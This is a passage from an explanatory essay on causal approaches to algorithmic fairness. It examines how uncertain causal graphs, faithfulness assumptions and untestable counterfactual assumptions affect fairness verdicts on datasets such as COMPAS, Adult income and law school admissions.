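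This weakens the reconciliations that rely on counterfactual fairness or a substitute outcome. If a lender may use only non-descendants of A and has none, it must give everyone the same prediction, so it cannot tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. A substitute outcome with no usable inputs would also be the same for everybody. All three criteria could be met for that outcome, but it would be useless for deciding who gets a loan.

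Kusner and colleagues avoid this by inferring hidden traits from the recorded features. Their methods were modestly less accurate. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.873 for a model that used all the features, 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, 0.918 for the method that used the unexplained parts of grades and scores, and 0.929 for the method that inferred a student's knowledge.

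These methods work only if race and sex do not influence the hidden trait. The model of knowledge builds in this assumption, since it has no arrow from race or sex to knowledge. But students acquire knowledge at school, and if race influences which schools they attend or how teachers treat them, knowledge is also a descendant of race. A prediction based on it would then not be counterfactually fair, even though it would count as fair under the model. Treating race or sex as a root cause and still making a useful prediction requires a trait that matters for success in law school and that a lifetime of unequal treatment has not changed.

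## Can data show that the assumed graph is right, and what follows if it is wrong?

Data can show that a causal graph is wrong but cannot show that it is right. A graph implies that certain variables are independent, and if the data show that they are dependent, something is wrong with the graph or the sample. When a graph passes this test, other graphs usually pass it too, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. Claims about what would have happened to a person if they had belonged to another group are even harder to check, because no experiment could test them.

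Plečko and Meinshausen found a contradiction of this kind in the Adult income data. Earlier fairness research had used a graph in which sex is independent of age and race, but in the data sex is related to both. Nobody thinks that age influences sex, so Plečko and Meinshausen attributed the relationship to the sampling and removed some records to weaken it. The test had shown that the graph and the sample did not match, but it had not shown which of them to change.

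### Graphs that fit the same data

The table shows what some graphs of the protected attribute A, the prediction R and the outcome Y imply, assuming no hidden common causes.

| Graphs | Independence they imply |
|---|---|
| A → R → Y, A ← R ← Y, A ← R → Y | Calibration, Y ⟂ A given R |
| A → Y → R, A ← Y ← R, A ← Y → R | Equalized odds, R ⟂ A given Y |
| A → Y ← R | Demographic parity, R ⟂ A |
| Any graph with all three arrows | None |

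Graphs in the same row fit exactly the same data. Finding that a prediction is calibrated therefore does not show whether group influences it.

In the earlier example of a poor town, the whole 24-point gap in default rates was spurious. If a lender predicts default for everyone from the town, R also records where a person grew up, and the graph is A ← R → Y.

Now suppose that housing discrimination determines where people grow up, so the graph is A → R → Y. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 grow up in the town, every combination of A, R and Y is exactly as common as before. But the gap is entirely an effect of group, and the lender's prediction is no longer counterfactually fair.

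*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reports that this ambiguity has convinced many researchers that fairness requires causal reasoning. The ambiguity also means that causal reasoning needs knowledge from outside the data, such as the order of events.

In the COMPAS counts, no two of race, rating and rearrest are independent, even given the third, so all six acyclic graphs with three arrows fit the counts perfectly. Placing race at the root leaves two graphs, one in which the rating influences rearrest and one in which rearrest influences the rating. The rating came first, which rules out the second graph. But a graph in which a hidden cause, such as unstable housing, influences both the rating and rearrest would fit the counts equally well.

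Outside knowledge used to restrict the graph can determine whether an analysis finds discrimination. In one experiment, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) estimated graphs under different restrictions and measured discrimination across them. Imposing a causal order on the variables strengthened the evidence of discrimination against group 0. Without the order, but with an arrow from A to one feature forbidden, the results pointed to no discrimination, but with much uncertainty. Forbidding an arrow to another feature gave the same result with confidence, so a confident result can come mostly from the restriction.

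### When effects cancel

Methods that learn graphs from data often assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. Suppose, for example, that members of group 1 are more likely to have a degree (W=1), but that employers pay them less for the same work. Both affect whether they repay a loan:

P(W=1) = 0.3 + 0.4A

P(Y=1) = 0.3 + 0.5W − 0.2A.

The base rate of repayment is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 in group 0 and 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.45 in group 1. Group influences repayment along two paths, but the effects cancel. Among people with a degree, 80% repay in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Among people without one, the rates are 30% and 10%.

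Equal base rates remove the obstacle that Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues identified, but a particular prediction can still fail the criteria. One lender might approve everyone with a degree, while another uses a lottery. In group 0, the second lender approves everyone with a degree and two sevenths of the others. In group 1, it approves five sevenths of the people with a degree and nobody else.

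| | Degree rule, group 0 | Degree rule, group 1 | Lottery, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Repayment among approved | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Repayment among rejected | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The lottery satisfies all three criteria, while the degree rule fails them all. But the lottery is hardly fair to individuals, since a person with a degree is certain to be approved in group 0 but has a 71% chance in group 1.

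An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would get this graph wrong. Group and repayment are independent overall but dependent among people with the same education, which is the pattern of a collider. The algorithm would therefore infer A → W ← Y, in which repaying a loan leads to a degree and group has no effect on repayment. We can tell this is wrong because people get their degrees before they borrow, but if we didn't know the order of events, we couldn't detect the mistake from the data.

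Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but approximate cancellation is enough to make an algorithm infer the wrong graph. If the last coefficient were −0.18 instead of −0.2, base rates would differ by two percentage points, and a sample of a few hundred applicants would probably be too small to detect the difference.

### Why no experiment can test a person's counterfactual

Even the correct graph does not determine what would have happened to a particular person. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore assume that people keep their rank when their group changes. They call this assumption quantile preservation and concede that it is "not testable, not even in principle".

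Suppose three people would score 1, 2 and 3 on a test if they all belonged to group 0, and 2, 3 and 4, in some order, if they all belonged to group 1. If they keep their ranks, everyone gains one point. If their ranks reverse, the person who scores 1 in group 0 would score 4 in group 1, and the person who scores 3 would score 2. As with the correlation in Silva's admissions example, even an ideal experiment could reveal only the two lists of scores, not which scores belong to the same person.

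Plečko and Meinshausen defend the assumption on other grounds. Matching ranks changes the data as little as possible and keeps people in the same order. They add that many genetic, parental and social influences on a woman would have been the same had she been born male. These are good reasons to adopt the assumption as a convention, but not evidence that it is true of anyone.

Their method uses COMPAS data to estimate the criminal record that each non-white man aged 30 would have had if he were white. One man's prior offenses fall from 17 to 13, and another's from 20 to 11. The second man's count falls further because the method also removes his two juvenile felonies, which the graph treats as a cause of later offenses. A claim as specific as his 11 prior offenses depends on both the graph and the assumption about ranks.

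If the assumption about ranks is false, Plečko and Meinshausen's method still achieves demographic parity but loses its guarantee for individuals. With resolving variables, the method then guarantees only that setting A leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged while those variables are held fixed. In the example, converting scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4 makes the groups match however the scores pair up. But if ranks reverse, the person who scored 1 is treated as having scored 2 when they would have scored 4.

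The remaining guarantee, demographic parity, still requires the right graph. If the graph omits an arrow from sex to salary, the method leaves that effect in the converted salaries, and demographic parity can fail. Anyone can detect this failure by comparing the predictions for men and women, but no similar check exists for the guarantee about individuals.

### How much does a wrong graph change the verdict?

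Researchers who do not know the graph can try to learn it with a discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the data. *FairPFN* cites *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022) for the warning that a mistaken graph can invalidate causal measures of fairness, for example by wrongly showing a variable as independent of the protected attribute. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) describes research in which different algorithms produced significantly different graphs from the same data, and small changes in the assumed graph led to significantly different conclusions about fairness.

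*Causal Humility* (2026) also found disagreement when it compared three algorithms on the Adult data. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths, including through marital status and working hours. GES found a sparser graph, in which sex still had a path to salary but race did not. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, left most of the relevant arrows unresolved. An auditor who used only GES might conclude that race has no effect on salary, even though the result shows only that GES did not find one.

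Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, used records of 299 heart failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They compared the graphs produced by four algorithms with one drawn up with a medical expert. The most successful algorithm found 10 of the expert graph's 27 connections and added 3 others. They then estimated the effects of gender under the expert graph and under the graph produced by FCI.

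| Effect of gender on death | Expert graph | FCI graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both effects changed sign, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because, under the expert graph, the standard deviations of both estimates exceeded 39%, and neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero. The graphs differed more clearly in how they classified variables. Under the FCI graph, every variable except ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, moved from the indirect effect to the spurious one. A court that forbids indirect effects but allows spurious ones would therefore treat those variables differently under each graph. The expert graph is not a reliable standard either, since it relies on one expert and the medical literature and contains cycles, which the usual methods do not allow.

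*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), however, reports that in tests on synthetic data, one of its methods was about as fair and accurate with a class of graphs learned by GES as with the true graph's equivalence class (all the graphs that imply the same independences). With 10 variables and 20 arrows, using the learned class reduced average unfairness from 0.264 for an ordinary model to about 0.08, though the results varied widely between data sets. Errors in a learned graph matter less if they do not affect which features count as descendants of A. But synthetic data usually contain no hidden causes or selection, and without these the test is easy.

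### Reporting a range instead of a number

When several causal models fit the data, an analyst can report the range of answers they imply, which is called partial identification. Fawkes and Evans's limit on the share of applicants whose decision could depend on group is a simple example.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, automate this for data with a limited number of categories. They use FCI to find graphs that fit the data and discard those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, they sample thousands of complete causal models that could have produced the data, calculate the fairness measure in each, and report the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. They prove that hidden causes need only a limited number of values for this purpose, such as 17 for hidden causes that affect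 four yes/no variables. In a simulation with 50,000 observations, these ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

They then applied the method to COMPAS scores above 5, comparing African-American defendants with all others, people over 30 with people under 30, and men with women. The table gives effects in percentage points. The direct effect is measured in the opposite direction from the other effects, so the positive figure for age means that treating people over 30 as younger would raise their scores.

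| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 | 25 |
| Age | 3 to 45 | −11 to −4 | −26 to 32 | −20 |
| Sex | 0 | −2 to 17 | −13 to 15 | 6 |

The direct and indirect effects of race are zero by assumption, because the graph contains no directed path from race to the score. Under this graph, the whole 25-point gap must be spurious, and COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. Plečko and Bareinboim used a different graph for the Broward County data and attributed most of the gap to direct and indirect effects. They grouped defendants differently, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, a court that forbids direct and indirect effects of race would find a violation under their graph but not under the first.

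Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair too, because an algorithm might infer a defendant's zip code, for example, and use it to discriminate. This concern is reasonable, but if all three effects count as unfair, whether the algorithm is judged fair with respect to race depends only on the observed gap, as it would under demographic parity.

The method does not require the protected attribute A to be a root, and it allows A to share hidden common causes with other variables, although the researchers ruled out arrows from criminal history to race, age or sex. The method can also combine several graphs, but the COMPAS analysis used only one for each attribute, so these ranges leave out uncertainty about the graph. The ranges also depend partly on how the method samples models, because the data do not determine which of the models that fit are more likely.

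### Preparing for the worst graph

In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) aims for predictions that are fair whichever of the possible graphs is true. The criterion is interventional fairness, which requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same whatever value A is set to, with any features considered legitimate held fixed.

Learning a graph with many features takes many independence tests, and their errors can accumulate. Chikahara therefore groups the features into clusters and learns only the connections between clusters. Some connections remain undirected because the data fit either direction. The method lists the sets of clusters that might be causes of A, adds other clusters where necessary to block noncausal paths, and estimates unfairness under each possibility. During training, it penalizes the largest of these estimates.

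The table compares the method with an ordinary model on three public data sets. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unfairness is the distance between the distributions of predictions under different values of A.

| Data | AUC, ordinary | AUC, Chikahara | Unfairness, ordinary | Unfairness, Chikahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
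| German credit | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.173 | 0.065 |
| OULAD student records | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

The method reduced unfairness by half or more, with little or moderate loss of accuracy. But Chikahara had to rely on graphs from earlier research to measure unfairness, so the figures depend on those graphs being right.

The method allows A to have causes of its own, but it assumes faithfulness and no hidden variable that influences two recorded features. When no arrow definitely points into A, the candidate graphs include one in which A is a root. In that graph, if no features are exempt, interventional fairness amounts to demographic parity. Guarding against the worst graph therefore pushes predictions toward demographic parity and, when base rates differ, away from calibration.

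### Learning from simulated causal models

*FairPFN* does not use an explicit graph. It trained a neural network on about 1.5 million simulated causal models. Each model produced a biased data set and a second set of outcomes without the effects of A, and the network learned to predict those outcomes from the biased data. A user provides a data set and specifies the protected attribute, and the network returns predictions without further training.

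On 40% of 600 synthetic data sets, no competing method was better on fairness or accuracy without being worse on the other. On law school and Adult data, the average effect of the protected attribute on predictions was below 0.01, and accuracy was comparable to an ordinary model's. Calculating that effect also required assuming a graph.

This method depends more on the root assumption than the previous two do. In every training simulation, A was a yes/no variable with no causes. On test data in which A did have causes, the network behaved like an ordinary classifier. The user sees predictions but no graph, so they would have no warning that the effect of A was still there. The network also handles only one protected attribute at a time. When it removed the effect of race from the law school predictions, their correlation with sex increased.

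Hidden traits raise a similar problem. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, consider a university that awards scholarships. The university does not want to use test scores directly because family background influences them, but the scores also reflect resilience, which nobody recorded. The paper's method adds a hidden variable for such a trait and assumes that it is independent of the protected attribute, which in this example is family background.

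Different models with hidden variables can produce identical data. Zheng and colleagues therefore place the hidden variable where the data almost always determine its relationships uniquely, except for which label belongs to which value. But this works only if the protected attribute does not influence the hidden variable. The same condition applies to law students' knowledge in Kusner and colleagues' model.

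### What each reconciliation assumes

In this table, "partly" means that data can contradict an assumption but cannot confirm it.

| Reconciliation | Assumption | Testable? |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria on the recorded outcome | Equal base rates and a suitable prediction | Yes |
| Correcting a faulty record | Group affects recording but not the true outcome | Only with outside evidence, such as a survey |
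| Predicting a substitute outcome | A is a root | Partly |
| | A does not influence the hidden traits used | Partly |
| Using outcomes from a fair world | The graph is right | Partly |
| | Individuals keep their rank | No |
| Changing the population | People respond to incentives as predicted | Yes, afterward |
| Choosing one criterion from the graph | The graph shows how the data became distorted | Partly |
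| | Faithfulness | Partly |
| Sorting causal paths | Only A and the confounders share hidden causes | Partly |
| | The chosen paths are fair | No, this is a value judgment |
| Comparing two perceptions of the same people | The data include everything relevant that came before | No, but an experiment can avoid the assumption |
| Estimating principal fairness | Detention never causes a crime | Partly |
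| | The data include everything relevant that the judge used | No, but randomizing decisions would avoid the assumption |
| Matching people across groups | Both groups contain similar people | Yes, for recorded features |
| | Matched people are alike in every way that matters | No |
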